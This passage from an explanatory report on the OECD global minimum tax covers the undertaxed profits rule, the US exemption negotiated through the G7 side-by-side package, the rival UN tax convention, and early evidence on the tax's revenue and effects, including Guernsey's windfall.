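It could still leave France and Spain. If it earned only €20 million a year in the two countries together, leaving would be cheaper than paying €25.675 million. If the UTPR applied across Europe and in several other large markets, leaving would usually cost far more than the tax. The number of early adopters matters less than how much profit multinationals would lose by avoiding them. Mason's unknown critical mass is the point at which few groups can afford to leave. Cui argues that the system would not be secure even then, because adopting parent states would still be giving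 money to havens. Chen cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the groups large enough to be covered would be subject to the minimum tax by 2025, which suggests that coverage was not the main obstacle.

Mason and Cui also disagree about what governments want. Mason assumes that a core of high-tax states wants to limit tax competition and will accept some costs to do so. Cui assumes that governments will eventually put national income first, and so finds it hard to explain why Germany, France, Britain and Japan adopted the IIR. They may have been cooperating for a common goal, or they may have made a mistake. The United States behaved more as Cui predicted. It never adopted the rules, and instead of giving in to the pressure Mason expected, it obtained an exemption from the IIR and the UTPR for its own groups. If a haven stays out, other states can therefore no longer use these two rules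 to collect the top-up tax on those groups.

### Legal objections to the undertaxed profits rule

Under the IIR, a parent company pays tax on the profit of a subsidiary it owns. But the French subsidiary in the example has to pay half the top-up tax on the haven company's profit, even though it may own no part of that company and may never have done business with it. Critics argue that international law does not let France tax foreign profit that has no connection to France.

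Defenders reply that the difference between owning a company and belonging to the same group is too small to decide whether a tax is legal. They add that rules like Subpart F were once controversial too. States can already tax a holding company on its foreign subsidiaries' profits, even if the holding company has no staff and contributed nothing to those profits.

Cui describes two readings of the rule. Under the first, France taxes French profit more heavily because the group pays little tax elsewhere. France could always tax French profit, but it would now be using that power to punish a company for another government's policy. Cui asks whether states could then penalise companies for another country's fossil fuel subsidies or its lack of a wealth tax. Under the second reading, France taxes the haven company's profit itself. This reading does not clearly explain why France should stop at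 15 percent or give credit for tax the haven has collected. Every state where a group operates could also claim the same right over its profits everywhere else. Cui finds the first reading closer to the text of the model rules, although much of the public debate assumes the second.

Tax treaties pose a more specific problem. In a 2002 case Mason mentions, France's highest administrative court held that the treaty with Switzerland prevented France from taxing a French company on its Swiss subsidiary's profits. The 2021 agreement can't override such treaties because it is a political statement and not legally binding. EU member states usually can't override them through ordinary legislation either, which was one reason to use an EU directive.

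The first major court test began in Belgium in July 2024, when AmFree, an American business association, challenged the Belgian UTPR. A year later the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It asked whether the rule violates the right to property, the freedom to conduct a business, equal treatment or the principle that a state taxes only what is connected to its territory. The last question comes closest to the objection about the French subsidiary. In November 2025 a group of law professors filed a brief defending the rule, according to Regfollower. In *Belgian Constitutional Court asks preliminary questions to CJEU on validity of UTPR*, the law firm Loyens & Loeff expected a decision by the end of 2026 and advised companies to keep preparing for the tax in the meantime.

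If the court struck down the UTPR, EU countries could still apply the IIR and domestic top-up taxes. A haven would still lose €25.675 million by staying out if the group's parent company were in Germany or Japan. But if the parent were in a state without an IIR, no EU country could use the UTPR to collect the money, and groups would again have a reason to move their headquarters to such states.

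## How the United States obtained an exemption

The United States was the largest parent state without an IIR. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the minimum tax, cites an estimate that American groups earn more than 40 percent of the profits the tax covers. Under the rules agreed in 2021, other states could top up the tax on those groups' profits in havens. After a temporary exemption expired at the end of 2025, they could also have topped up the tax on profits the groups earned in the United States.

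### The memorandum and the retaliatory tax

President Trump signed a memorandum on the agreement on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), instructed the Treasury Secretary to notify the OECD that the Biden administration's commitments had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress adopted them.

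The memorandum changed little legally, because Congress had never adopted the rules and the agreement was not binding. The Bangkok Post's *Trump effectively pulls US out of global corporate tax deal* explained that the memorandum also could not stop countries such as France or Japan from collecting a top-up tax from American companies. Trump therefore also gave the Treasury 60 days to propose countermeasures against foreign taxes that were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies. That description could cover digital services taxes as well as the UTPR.

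Congress soon had its own countermeasure in Section 899 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main tax bill of 2025. The section, which became known as the "revenge tax", would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the bill classed as unfair, including the UTPR.

Suppose a French company has €1 billion of taxable income in the United States, and the extra tax is five percentage points. The company would pay €50 million more a year. In the earlier example, France's half of the top-up tax on a group with €200 million of profit in a haven was €12.8375 million. France would have to collect that amount from about four American groups to match that one company's extra tax.

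The UTPR works only if multinational groups need access to the large markets that apply it. Section 899 threatened the governments of those markets in a similar way, since their companies and investors could not easily leave the United States. As with FATCA, only a country with a large market could make such a threat.

### The G7 understanding

The US Treasury proposed that the American tax system and the minimum tax operate "side by side", with American groups exempt from the IIR and the UTPR. On 26 June 2025 it announced that the other G7 countries had agreed, and the G7 published the terms two days later. In response, the Senate removed section 899 from the bill, according to Mondaq's *G7 and US Treasury announce agreement on Pillar Two and Section 899*.

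The G7 (2025) called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding and accepted a full exemption for American groups from both rules, covering foreign and domestic profits. The governments also promised to address any substantial new risk of profit shifting or unfair competition, simplify the minimum tax and consider better treatment for tax credits tied to real activity. Soong and Petitjean (2025) pointed out in *G7 Deal Shields U.S. Firms From Some Pillar 2 Minimum Tax Rules* that American groups would still have to pay domestic top-up taxes.

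The Cato Institute argues that the United States made concessions too. The act that Trump signed on 4 July tightened GILTI, and the G7 had taken the planned changes into account. But the G7 accepted the exemption while section 899 was still a threat, and its statement leaves little doubt that the threat influenced its decision.

The Inclusive Framework still had to agree to the understanding. Some countries objected, and at one point the German chancellor declared the project dead, as Tim Sarson, head of tax policy at the accounting firm KPMG, recalls in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*. Some EU members were still objecting in December, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*. Negotiators wanted a deal before the temporary exemption for American groups expired on 31 December. They missed that date, but the Inclusive Framework,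 which by then had 147 members, approved the side-by-side package on 5 January 2026.

### What the package switches off

A group can use the exemption if its ultimate parent company is in a qualifying country. If it does, other states must treat the group's top-up tax as zero when they apply the IIR and the UTPR. The exemption applies to financial years from 2026 and covers the group's subsidiaries everywhere and its share of joint ventures. This includes subsidiaries owned through a third country, so Luxembourg could no longer apply its IIR to an American group's holding company there.

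| Who could collect tax on an American group's profit in a haven | 2025 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The haven, through a domestic top-up tax | Yes | Yes |
| A state with an intermediate holding company, through the IIR | Yes | No |
| Other states where the group operates, through the UTPR | Yes | No |
| The United States, through its own tax on foreign profit | Yes | Yes |

Domestic top-up taxes also keep their priority over the American tax. A haven calculates its top-up without subtracting what a multinational owes the United States on the same profit, and the United States must give credit for the haven's tax. The United States had preferred that its own tax come first, as Christians (2025) recounts in *Minimum Tax, Maximum Governance*.

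Whether a group is exempt depends on where its ultimate parent is located. If a German group and an American group have identical subsidiaries in a haven without a domestic top-up tax, Germany can top up the tax on the German group's profit there, but no country can apply either of the two rules to the American group's profit. The German group would not get the exemption by owning an American subsidiary. It would have to move its ultimate parent to the United States.

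### Averaging across countries

The justification for the exemption is that the United States already has a minimum tax on foreign profit. The act of July 2025 renamed GILTI "net CFC tested income" and abolished its exclusion for a 10 percent return on factories and equipment. The United States now charges 12.6 percent and lets the company subtract 90 percent of its foreign tax from its US bill. The company therefore owes nothing once its average foreign rate reaches 14 percent, which is the figure usually given for the new rate.

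Suppose an American group earns €100 in a country that taxes it at zero and €100 in a country that taxes it at 28 percent. It pays €28 on €200, an average of 14 percent. The American tax before credits is €25.20, and the credit for foreign tax, 90 percent of €28, is also €25.20, so the group owes the United States nothing. The common rules apply to each country separately. If the group has no staff or assets in the first country, it would owe a top-up tax of €15 on the untaxed €100, however much tax it paid in the second.

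The American tax can also be the stricter of the two, because it no longer has a deduction for real activity. The next table uses the earlier example of the haven that collects €4 million on €200 million of profit. It shows the total tax on that profit if the haven has no domestic top-up tax, using the 5 percent deduction that applies from 2033.

| | Small office in the haven | Large factory in the haven |
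|---|---|---|
| Common rules | €29.7 million | €22.2 million |
| American tax, no other foreign profit | €25.6 million | €25.6 million |
| American tax, another €200 million taxed at 25 percent in Germany | €5.8 million | €5.8 million |

The Cato Institute's claim that the American system is more stringent is true for the group with the factory and no other foreign profit, but not for the group in the last row, where tax paid in Germany shelters almost all the profit in the haven. Groups that sell in many large economies usually have some highly taxed profit of this kind. The Cato Institute puts American companies' overall tax rates above 15 percent even before the reform, but this doesn't show that the American system is more stringent, because a group can pay more than 15 percent overall and still gain by moving profit to a haven.

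### What a haven gains by dropping its tax

An American group with the German profit in the table now pays €29.675 million on its haven profit if the haven has a domestic top-up tax, and €5.8 million if it does not. Moving to a rival haven without the tax would save the group about €23.9 million a year, compared with €50,000 under the original rules.

The package bars havens from exempting only American groups from their domestic top-up taxes, which would be the cheapest response for them. According to the OECD, a domestic top-up tax keeps its qualified status only if it treats all groups alike, whether or not they use the exemption. The members also agreed not to recognise conditional or discriminatory taxes when they calculate effective tax rates, which should also block the selective top-up tax that Cui had suggested.

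A haven can still repeal the tax for everyone. Suppose it hosts one German and one American group, each with €200 million of profit and a small office. If it repeals the tax, it loses €25.675 million from each group, or €51.35 million in total, and Germany collects the amount the German group no longer pays the haven. At a tax rate of 2 percent, each new American group of the same size brings in €4 million, so the haven needs 13 of them to break even. Repeal looks more attractive if nearly all the haven's business is American and it expects to lose that business to a rival. Sarson considers repeal a real possibility for havens that depend mostly on American investment.

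No such wave of repeals had appeared by May 2026, when the number of domestic top-up taxes in the OECD's record was still rising. Regfollower lists Kuwait, Oman and Kenya among the latest additions, although Kenya had refused to join the 2021 agreement.

### Whether other large countries can follow

The conditions for the exemption closely fit the US tax system, though they do not name the United States. A qualifying country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent. A 20 percent rate with a general deduction for a quarter of all income counts as 15 percent, so it falls short. The country's large corporate groups must also face a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 percent on the profit in their accounts.

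The country must also tax its companies' foreign profits even when their subsidiaries do not pay them out. It may leave out income that other countries generally tax heavily, such as oil profits, but not royalties, which are easy to move. It must stop companies from using tax paid on active business abroad to reduce what they owe on lightly taxed passive income, such as interest. It must also credit other countries' domestic top-up taxes like any other foreign tax.

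Finally, there must be no material risk that the country's groups pay less than 15 percent on their overall profits, at home or abroad. The Inclusive Framework judges this for all the groups together and over time, so individual groups can fall well below 15 percent without disqualifying the country. This is why a tax that falls to zero at an average rate of 14 percent can meet the condition.

Countries that meet only the domestic conditions can get a smaller exemption if they had the necessary laws in force on 1 January 2026. It stops other states from applying the UTPR to profits that a group earns in its home country, but both rules can still apply to the group's foreign profits.

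Only the United States had qualified for the full exemption when the OECD published the package. OECD Pillars, a website that tracks the rules, still listed no other country in June 2026. The Inclusive Framework had set a mid-2026 deadline for assessing existing tax systems. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* suggests China, India and Brazil as possible candidates.

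China and India signed the 2021 agreement but had not introduced the minimum tax when the package came out. Countries may choose other ways of securing 15 percent, the OECD notes in its *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status*. But without an exemption, Chinese and Indian groups remain subject to both rules abroad. According to Sarson, China had pressed for a broader definition of the tax incentives that groups may count as tax paid, and got less than it wanted.

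Sarson thinks the conditions leave little room for countries without an American-style minimum tax to negotiate their own exemption. A country could meet one of the domestic conditions by adopting a domestic top-up tax, so copying the United States would partly mean joining the system. But the conditions will hold only to the extent that members are willing to enforce them. Like the United States, China has a large market and could threaten foreign companies, and no government has yet shown that it would risk such a dispute to collect the UTPR from Chinese groups.

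### Changing national laws

Each country with an IIR or a UTPR must write the exemption into its own law. The OECD expects late adopters to backdate it to the start of 2026, unless their constitutions prevent this. A country that is late because of such an obstacle may keep applying the UTPR to American groups, but only to collect its own share of the tax. If France and Spain were each entitled to half the tax and Spain had adopted the exemption, France could not claim Spain's half.

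The European Commission announced on 12 January 2026 that member states could apply the package under Article 32 of the EU's directive, an existing provision on safe harbours. The EU therefore did not have to amend the directive, which would have required unanimity. Wolters Kluwer doubts that Article 32 is a sufficient legal basis, especially for the new tax incentive rules, because it covers cases where the top-up tax falls to zero and those rules might only reduce the tax.

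National legislation followed at different speeds. Liechtenstein's government attached the package to a bill amending its minimum tax law. Cyprus held a consultation until 5 September on aligning its law with EU and international requirements, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus moves to tighten minimum tax rules for large companies* (2026). Officials also had to settle what happens to groups that move in or out of the exemption, for example after a merger. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Working on Continuity Guidance for 'Side-by-Side' Deal* (2026) reported that an Irish official said in March that officials were drafting guidance on this.

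### The review due by 2029

The Inclusive Framework has promised to finish reviewing the arrangement by 2029. It will examine how many countries have domestic top-up taxes, whether exempt groups have gained a competitive advantage, whether groups have moved their headquarters, and whether more profit is appearing in havens without a domestic top-up tax.

Members have committed to act if the review finds substantial risks, but they have not agreed what they would do or what figures would count as substantial. A qualifying country must also report important changes to its tax system, such as a cut in its corporate rate, within three months, and the members will then "consider the best path forward". Nothing in the package ends the exemption automatically, and members that wanted to withdraw it would probably face the threat of another section 899.

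### Critics and defenders

Alex Cobham of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, called the package "an alarming subjugation of state sovereignty". He argued that governments gave up the right to tax businesses operating within their borders. The network estimates that tax abuse by American companies costs France $14 billion a year, Germany $16 billion and Britain $9 billion, according to Regfollower. These are estimates of existing losses, not of the exemption's effect, since the minimum tax would have recovered only part of the money. Cobham's complaint that the OECD published no estimate of the losses is harder to answer, as is the objection that the public cannot find out which countries opposed the deal.

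Wolters Kluwer's more technical analysis also points to a loss, because the UTPR no longer serves as a last resort for American groups. The system therefore relies on havens to keep their taxes in place, but the same package has given them less reason to do so.

Goldstein (2026), a former Biden administration official, defends the package in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on*. He argues that the likely alternative was American retaliation, which could have wrecked the minimum tax. Goldstein counts more than 65 countries that have begun to implement the rules, and expects governments to find it easier to repair a working system than to build a new one. Governments can still collect from American groups through domestic top-up taxes.

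The money gives havens a reason to keep these taxes. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, Speck (2026) notes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*. But many havens passed their laws while other states could still collect from American groups. The forecasts therefore show that keeping the tax is profitable for now, but not whether havens would keep it if a rival offered companies a better deal. Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, told the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. How much of the minimum tax is preserved for American groups depends on whether havens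 keep their own taxes.

The Cato Institute regards the package as a step towards dismantling the system, and expects what remains to shrink into a burden mainly on European companies. It notes that Estonia has asked for more flexibility and that more than ten other EU members have raised similar concerns. American policy could also change again. Clausing proposes bringing the American tax closer to what other countries are doing in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*.

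### A rival convention at the United Nations

Long before the exemption, many developing countries wanted to move tax negotiations out of the OECD. Christians traces the dispute to a 2015 conference in Addis Ababa, where more than 100 of them called for a world tax body or a larger role for the UN. OECD members refused, and within months the OECD announced the Inclusive Framework. In 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution from the African Group, led by Nigeria, that opened the way to a UN tax convention.

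Governments are negotiating a UN framework convention on tax and two protocols. One protocol covers the taxation of cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other covers tax disputes. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that the sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to run until 10 December. Three more rounds are to follow before the text goes to the General Assembly in September 2027.

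The talks on a UN tax convention have become more detailed but have not settled the main conflicts. In August negotiators in New York began drafting the text line by line, but left open who may tax what and how much authority the OECD should keep, according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026). A revised draft appeared on 16 November. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* found that it met some governments' demands but left several of the most important questions unresolved.

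Cobham hopes the convention will lead countries to tax companies where they employ people and sell goods instead of where they declare profit. A haven where a company has only a small office and few customers would then have little to tax. Only eight countries voted against the terms of reference for the talks, but they included the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, where many multinationals are based. The United States has said it will reject the outcome.

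A majority at the UN can adopt a text but can't bind countries that stay out. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments want to oblige members to renegotiate their tax treaties to match the convention. The United States could decline to renegotiate its own. Christians expects years of overlapping negotiations at the OECD and the UN that may not produce better rules, but thinks the effort is worthwhile because it forces rich countries to discuss who gets to decide.

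### Digital taxation after the exemption

The package did not settle the dispute over digital services taxes. The G7 had promised only "a constructive dialogue" on the digital economy, and the exemption covers only the IIR and the UTPR. In autumn 2026 the members of the Inclusive Framework asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The OECD and the UN are therefore both working on the problem.

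Both face the obstacle that stopped Pillar One, because changing the physical presence rule in American tax treaties requires American consent. A government can still introduce a digital services tax alone, but it risks American tariffs or another version of section 899.

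## What the minimum tax has changed so far

The first countries began applying the minimum tax in January 2024, two years before the exemption for American groups took effect. Most of the evidence on its effects comes from company accounts for that first year. Tax returns will eventually give a fuller picture, but Forvis Mazars' *OECD Eases GloBE Filing Concerns* (2026) notes that in many jurisdictions the first ones were due only from 30 June 2026.

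### Groups just above and below the threshold

The minimum tax applies to groups above a revenue threshold of €750 million a year. Groups just above and just below the threshold may be alike in most other ways, so comparing them can help measure the tax's effects. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Hugger, O'Reilly and Contreras, 2026), an OECD working paper, makes this comparison using financial and ownership data from Orbis, a commercial database of companies. The data cover 2022 and 2023, before the tax applied, and 2024, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

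Economists call the method difference in differences. For effective tax rates it amounts to:

effect of the tax = change in the rate of groups above the threshold − change in the rate of groups below it

If the average rate rose from 20 to 21.5 percent for groups above the threshold and fell from 20 to 19.8 percent for those below it, the estimated effect of the tax would be 1.7 percentage points. Events that affect both kinds of group equally, such as a rise in interest rates, cancel out. The estimate is right only if the two averages would have changed by the same amount without the tax.

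EY puts the estimated increase in effective tax rates at 1 to 2 percentage points. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026), a critical commentary from the Cato Institute, cites a figure of 1.7 points from the paper. Andersen's *2026 OECD Corporate Tax Update* (2026) explains that the increase came mainly from larger tax bills rather than lower profits. Rates rose for groups that had low rates before the reform and were therefore most exposed to a top-up tax, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

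Hugger and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment. They also estimated from the change in tax rates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of corporate tax revenue worldwide, as Thomas reported for Reuters.

### The limits of a one-year comparison

The revenue figure extrapolates from groups near the threshold to much larger ones. If all the groups under the minimum tax together earned €5,000 billion, a rise of 1.7 percentage points in their tax rate would bring in €85 billion. But most of that profit belongs to groups far above the threshold, and their rise can't be measured by comparison with exempt companies, because any company similar to Apple, for example, would also be too large to be exempt. If the average rise across all the profit were only 1 point, the revenue would be €50 billion.

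The accounts also can't show whether companies have stopped shifting profits, because they give one tax rate for the whole group. For example, the group with €200 million of profit in a haven might earn another €800 million at home, where the tax rate is 25 percent.

| | Tax in the haven | Tax at home | Rate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the minimum tax | €4 million | €200 million | 20.4% |
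| The profit stays in the haven, which collects a top-up tax | €29.7 million | €200 million | 23.0% |
| The group books the profit at home instead | €0 | €250 million | 25.0% |

An average rise of 1.7 points could come from many groups paying top-up tax on profits they still shift, or from fewer groups bringing profits home, because either would raise a group's tax rate.

The comparison misses some effects on tax rates. The United Arab Emirates introduced its first general corporate tax, at 9 percent, in June 2023, and Koch and colleagues note that its government linked the reform to the minimum tax. Groups below the threshold also pay the UAE tax. Because the comparison subtracts any change in their tax rates, it leaves out part of the increase.

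The system was also far from complete in 2024. Koch and colleagues count 35 domestic top-up taxes, 32 income inclusion rules and no undertaxed profits rules that year. The effect may have grown since as more countries joined, though the American exemption and the new treatment of tax incentives have tended to reduce it since January 2026.

One year is an especially short time for judging investment. Companies plan factories and data centres years ahead, so much of their 2024 spending followed from earlier decisions. The investment and employment figures also cover whole corporate groups, so they would not show a company moving 500 jobs from Ireland to Poland.

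Michel calls the OECD's reassurance premature. Michel applies recent research on how companies respond to taxes and expects the 1.7-point increase to eventually reduce investment by about 8 percent. The British estimates by Bilicka and colleagues imply a much smaller loss, roughly 1.4 to 3.1 percent. Both figures may be too high for this tax, because the deduction for payroll and tangible assets exempts part of the profit from real investment. Michel acknowledges this but notes that the deduction will shrink.

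### Why the revenue forecasts fell

The OECD uses a model to estimate the tax's effects over a longer period. Its latest results (OECD, 2026), published with the threshold study, compare a world in which countries apply the tax as they do now with one in which no country applies it. In the model, the tax reduces profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 percent. It raises effective tax rates by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points in the average jurisdiction and by 5.5 to 6.9 points in investment hubs, and narrows the gaps between jurisdictions' rates by 19 to 25 percent.

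Gidron and colleagues estimate that companies shifted $1,038 billion of profit to havens in 2023. With reductions of these percentages, companies would shift $235 billion to $463 billion less, and at least $575 billion would still end up in havens. This fits the earlier example, in which the group still saves about €20 million a year by booking its profit in the haven. Some groups will stop shifting profit because the smaller saving no longer makes it worthwhile, but many will continue. How many depends on how strongly companies respond to a smaller saving, which economists have disagreed about for years.

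The OECD's revenue forecasts used to be much higher:

| Published | Additional revenue per year | Share of worldwide corporate tax |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023, forecast | $220 billion | 9% |
| January 2024, forecast | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% |
| July 2026, forecast | $91–155 billion | 3.2–5.4% |
| July 2026, estimate for 2024 | $90–124 billion | 2.4–3.4% |

The last two rows must use different totals for worldwide corporate tax, because nearly the same dollar amount is 3.2 percent of the total in one and 2.4 percent in the other. In dollars, the first-year estimate falls within the range of the new forecast. This is surprising, because only some countries applied the tax that year, and it suggests that either the forecast is conservative or the first-year estimate is too high.

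The forecast of $220 billion was an increase from $150 billion in 2020 and relied on company data from 2018, according to International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*. Bunn noted at the time, in the Tax Foundation article *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Impact Assessment Misses*, that $220 billion was about as much as the entire American corporate tax had raised in 2019 or 2020. For the 2024 forecast, the OECD used data for 2017 to 2020 and revised how it modelled the deduction for real activity and the interaction with the American GILTI, Regfollower reports. Agence Europe's *Tax revenues will increase by between $155 and $192 billion each year* adds that the OECD then expected the amount of low-taxed profit to fall by around 80 percent. Profit booked in a haven stops being low-taxed if the haven collects a top-up tax, even if the profit stays there,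 so this was not a forecast that 80 percent of shifted profit would return home.

The 2026 forecast also accounts for which countries have adopted the tax. It includes the exemption for American groups and the safe harbour for tax incentives, which did not exist when the OECD made the earlier forecasts.

Michel argues that the early forecasts were optimistic by design because they assumed that almost every country would take part and allowed too little for the exceptions any political compromise would need. Both criticisms hold up well. Michel also attributes the revenue shortfall partly to a decline in profit shifting, but Gidron and colleagues found that the share of foreign profits that companies shift fell only slightly, while the dollar amount grew. Michel says the tax raised about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023, which is correct when revenue is measured as a share of corporate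 tax. In dollars, the tax raised roughly half the projected amount, and that was in its first year, before it was fully in place.

Some researchers had expected less from the start. The EU Tax Observatory, an EU-funded research group, warned that loopholes had weakened the agreement (Fortune, 2023). According to the European Business Review, the observatory calculated that a 15 percent minimum without exceptions would have raised about $270 billion in 2023, but that the actual rules would raise less than 5 percent of worldwide corporate tax revenue. The OECD's forecast is now in about the same range.

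A study of Slovakia suggests that high-tax countries may gain as much from profits that stay at home as from the top-up tax itself. It uses tax returns, financial statements and country-by-country reports for all the multinationals active there. According to Regfollower, the study predicts a 4 percent increase in Slovak corporate tax revenue, half from Slovakia's own top-up taxes and half from ordinary tax on profits that companies no longer shift abroad. This too is a simulation, and the gain from reduced profit shifting will appear only if companies respond as the study assumes.

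### Which countries and havens have adopted the rules

By 2026, 62 jurisdictions had a domestic top-up tax, 47 had an income inclusion rule and 33 had an undertaxed profits rule. Koch and colleagues found that, of the 218 jurisdictions they could check, 33 had adopted all three, 30 had adopted one or two, and 155 had adopted none. Adoption is still spreading. For example, Saudi Arabia announced in November 2026 that it would introduce a domestic top-up tax in January 2027 (Ata 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*).

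Europe accounts for 26 of the 33 undertaxed profits rules and Asia for four. Koch and colleagues warn that the global minimum tax could turn into a mainly European project. But many of the 155 countries have few large companies of their own and attract little shifted profit. The absence of the United States, China and India matters much more, because many large groups have their parent companies there.

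Koch and colleagues combined four published lists of tax havens and kept the 22 jurisdictions that appeared on at least two. Of these, 14 had a domestic top-up tax by 2026, including Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bahamas. The other eight were China, Costa Rica, Lebanon, Malta, Panama, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands. Since 2025, Bermuda has charged large multinationals a 15 percent corporate tax that works much like a top-up tax, so in practice it belongs with the first group. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands still charge no corporate tax, although both signed the 2021 agreement.

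Havens seem to consider whether another country would otherwise collect the tax. Koch and colleagues compared 104 countries and looked at the ten largest investor countries for each. The probability that a host country had a domestic top-up tax was 7.7 percentage points higher for each additional investor country with an income inclusion rule. They found no such link for the undertaxed profits rule. Part of the result may come from the EU, whose members invest heavily in one another. The directive required them to adopt the income inclusion rule, and most also chose to introduce a domestic top-up tax. But if income inclusion rules do encourage host countries to adopt a top-up tax, the American exemption could slow adoption in places that depend on American companies.

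### Guernsey's windfall

Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel with about 64,000 people, has a standard corporate tax rate of zero. Its domestic top-up tax has applied to large groups since January 2025. Officials had forecast that the tax would raise £10 million to £40 million a year. They and many people in the finance industry expected more companies to leave than did. Charles Parkinson, the politician in charge of the island's treasury, had argued for years that the forecasts were tens of millions of pounds too low.

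On 30 September 2026 he presented new figures to the island's parliament. The baseline was now £93 million a year, according to Guernsey Press' *Parkinson is vindicated by revised Pillar Two estimates* (2026). After allowing for companies that relocate, the government expected £88 million for 2025, £84 million for 2026 and £79 million for 2027. Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026) compares the total of about £250 million with an earlier estimate of £120 million for the same three years.

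The allowance for departures is small, cutting the baseline by about 5 percent in the first year and 15 percent in the third. Parkinson told the Financial Times, in a passage Speck quotes, that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were relocating. Guernsey has little corporate tax to lose because it used to charge most companies nothing, but it also loses jobs and income tax whenever a company leaves.

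The new figures are still forecasts. Guernsey's officials recalculated their estimate after neighbouring Jersey received its first payments for 2025. Parkinson called Jersey's receipts the first real-world evidence of how businesses had reacted, but asked the parliament not to treat Guernsey's expected money as "cash in our pocket". He expects receipts to stay high for two or three years and then decline as companies adapt. Even so, the government proposed delaying a new sales tax by a year, until 2029, and wants to spend part of the windfall on keeping the island attractive to business.

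Jersey and Bermuda also expect large windfalls, and Ireland expects a much larger one. The Irish Times reports that the Irish government expects the top-up tax to yield €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. If the groups concerned would otherwise pay Ireland's normal rate of 12.5 percent, €3 billion corresponds to about €120 billion of excess profit. In 2021 the government expected to lose up to €2 billion from the whole agreement, which then still included Pillar One.

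In Switzerland, by contrast, experts doubt that the tax will raise the 1.5 billion to 3.5 billion Swiss francs the government forecast, partly because of the American exemption, according to Swissinfo. An analysis of the companies with available data found that the two largest contributors paid three quarters of the tax, so revenue would fall sharply if either company booked its profit elsewhere. The analysis lacked data on the Swiss subsidiaries of foreign groups, so the final total may differ.

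### Whether the havens' revenue is a success

The minimum tax is meant to curb profit shifting, but it also raises revenue for the havens where companies shift their profits. Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the havens' revenue is the wrong way to judge the tax. In a passage quoted by Speck, he argues that policymakers should ask whether multinationals pay more tax overall and whether they have less reason to shift profits.

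The answer to his first question is probably yes. The threshold study found higher tax rates, and individual companies report paying the new tax. Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026) says Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard all owed top-up taxes for 2025. It makes no difference to a company which government receives the money.

The answer to his second question is less satisfying, because the windfalls suggest that a lot of profit has stayed in the havens. The reward for shifting profit has shrunk by more than half in the earlier example, but it hasn't disappeared. Even if the full 15 percent were due, Guernsey would need £620 million of excess profit a year to collect £93 million. Some of that profit comes from real work in insurance and finance. But if groups had moved all their shifted profit home, Guernsey would collect little extra tax,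 and the high-tax countries would be taxing that profit at 25 percent instead of Guernsey taxing it at 15 percent.

So when a haven's revenue rises, companies are paying more tax, but it isn't going to the countries the profit came from. Those countries may still gain later. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) models competition between havens and a high-tax country and finds that a 15 percent minimum raises worldwide revenue by $136 billion a year, though the havens lose revenue while the high-tax country gains. The model also predicts that havens will charge large groups the minimum and keep a lower rate for small ones, as Ireland, Switzerland and Bermuda have done. The predicted loss to havens has not happened in Guernsey so far, but the decline Parkinson expects would be a step towards it. John Vella of Oxford University told the Financial Times that companies will want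 to see how the rules settle before they react, so the longer-term effects will become clear only over the next few years.

### Michel's case for national minimum taxes

Michel accepts that tax rates rose but doubts that a worldwide agreement was needed to raise them. In the threshold study, rates rose most for groups whose home country applied an income inclusion rule to them. Increases for other groups were smaller and less certain. Any country can tax its own companies on their foreign profits, as the United States has done since 2017. Michel concludes that governments acting separately could have achieved much the same result without the undertaxed profits rule and the reporting that goes with the agreement.

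The finding suggests that home countries' rules caused most of the change in 2024. It offers little evidence about the undertaxed profits rule, which no country applied that year. Governments had been free to tax their companies this way for decades, but most kept their rules weak to protect their own multinationals. In 2024 more than 30 jurisdictions had income inclusion rules in force, most of them in Europe, where a common directive required them. The United States could act alone more easily than most countries, since few companies could do without its market.

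Michel's other evidence is that the minimum tax had a smaller effect on the tax rates of American groups than on those of the full sample. The OECD attributes this partly to the tax they already paid at home and partly to a temporary safe harbour. Michel infers that exempting them in 2026 has not materially weakened the minimum tax. But in 2024 American groups had not yet faced the undertaxed profits rule, one of the two rules from which they are now exempt, so data from that year can't show how much more they would have paid under it.

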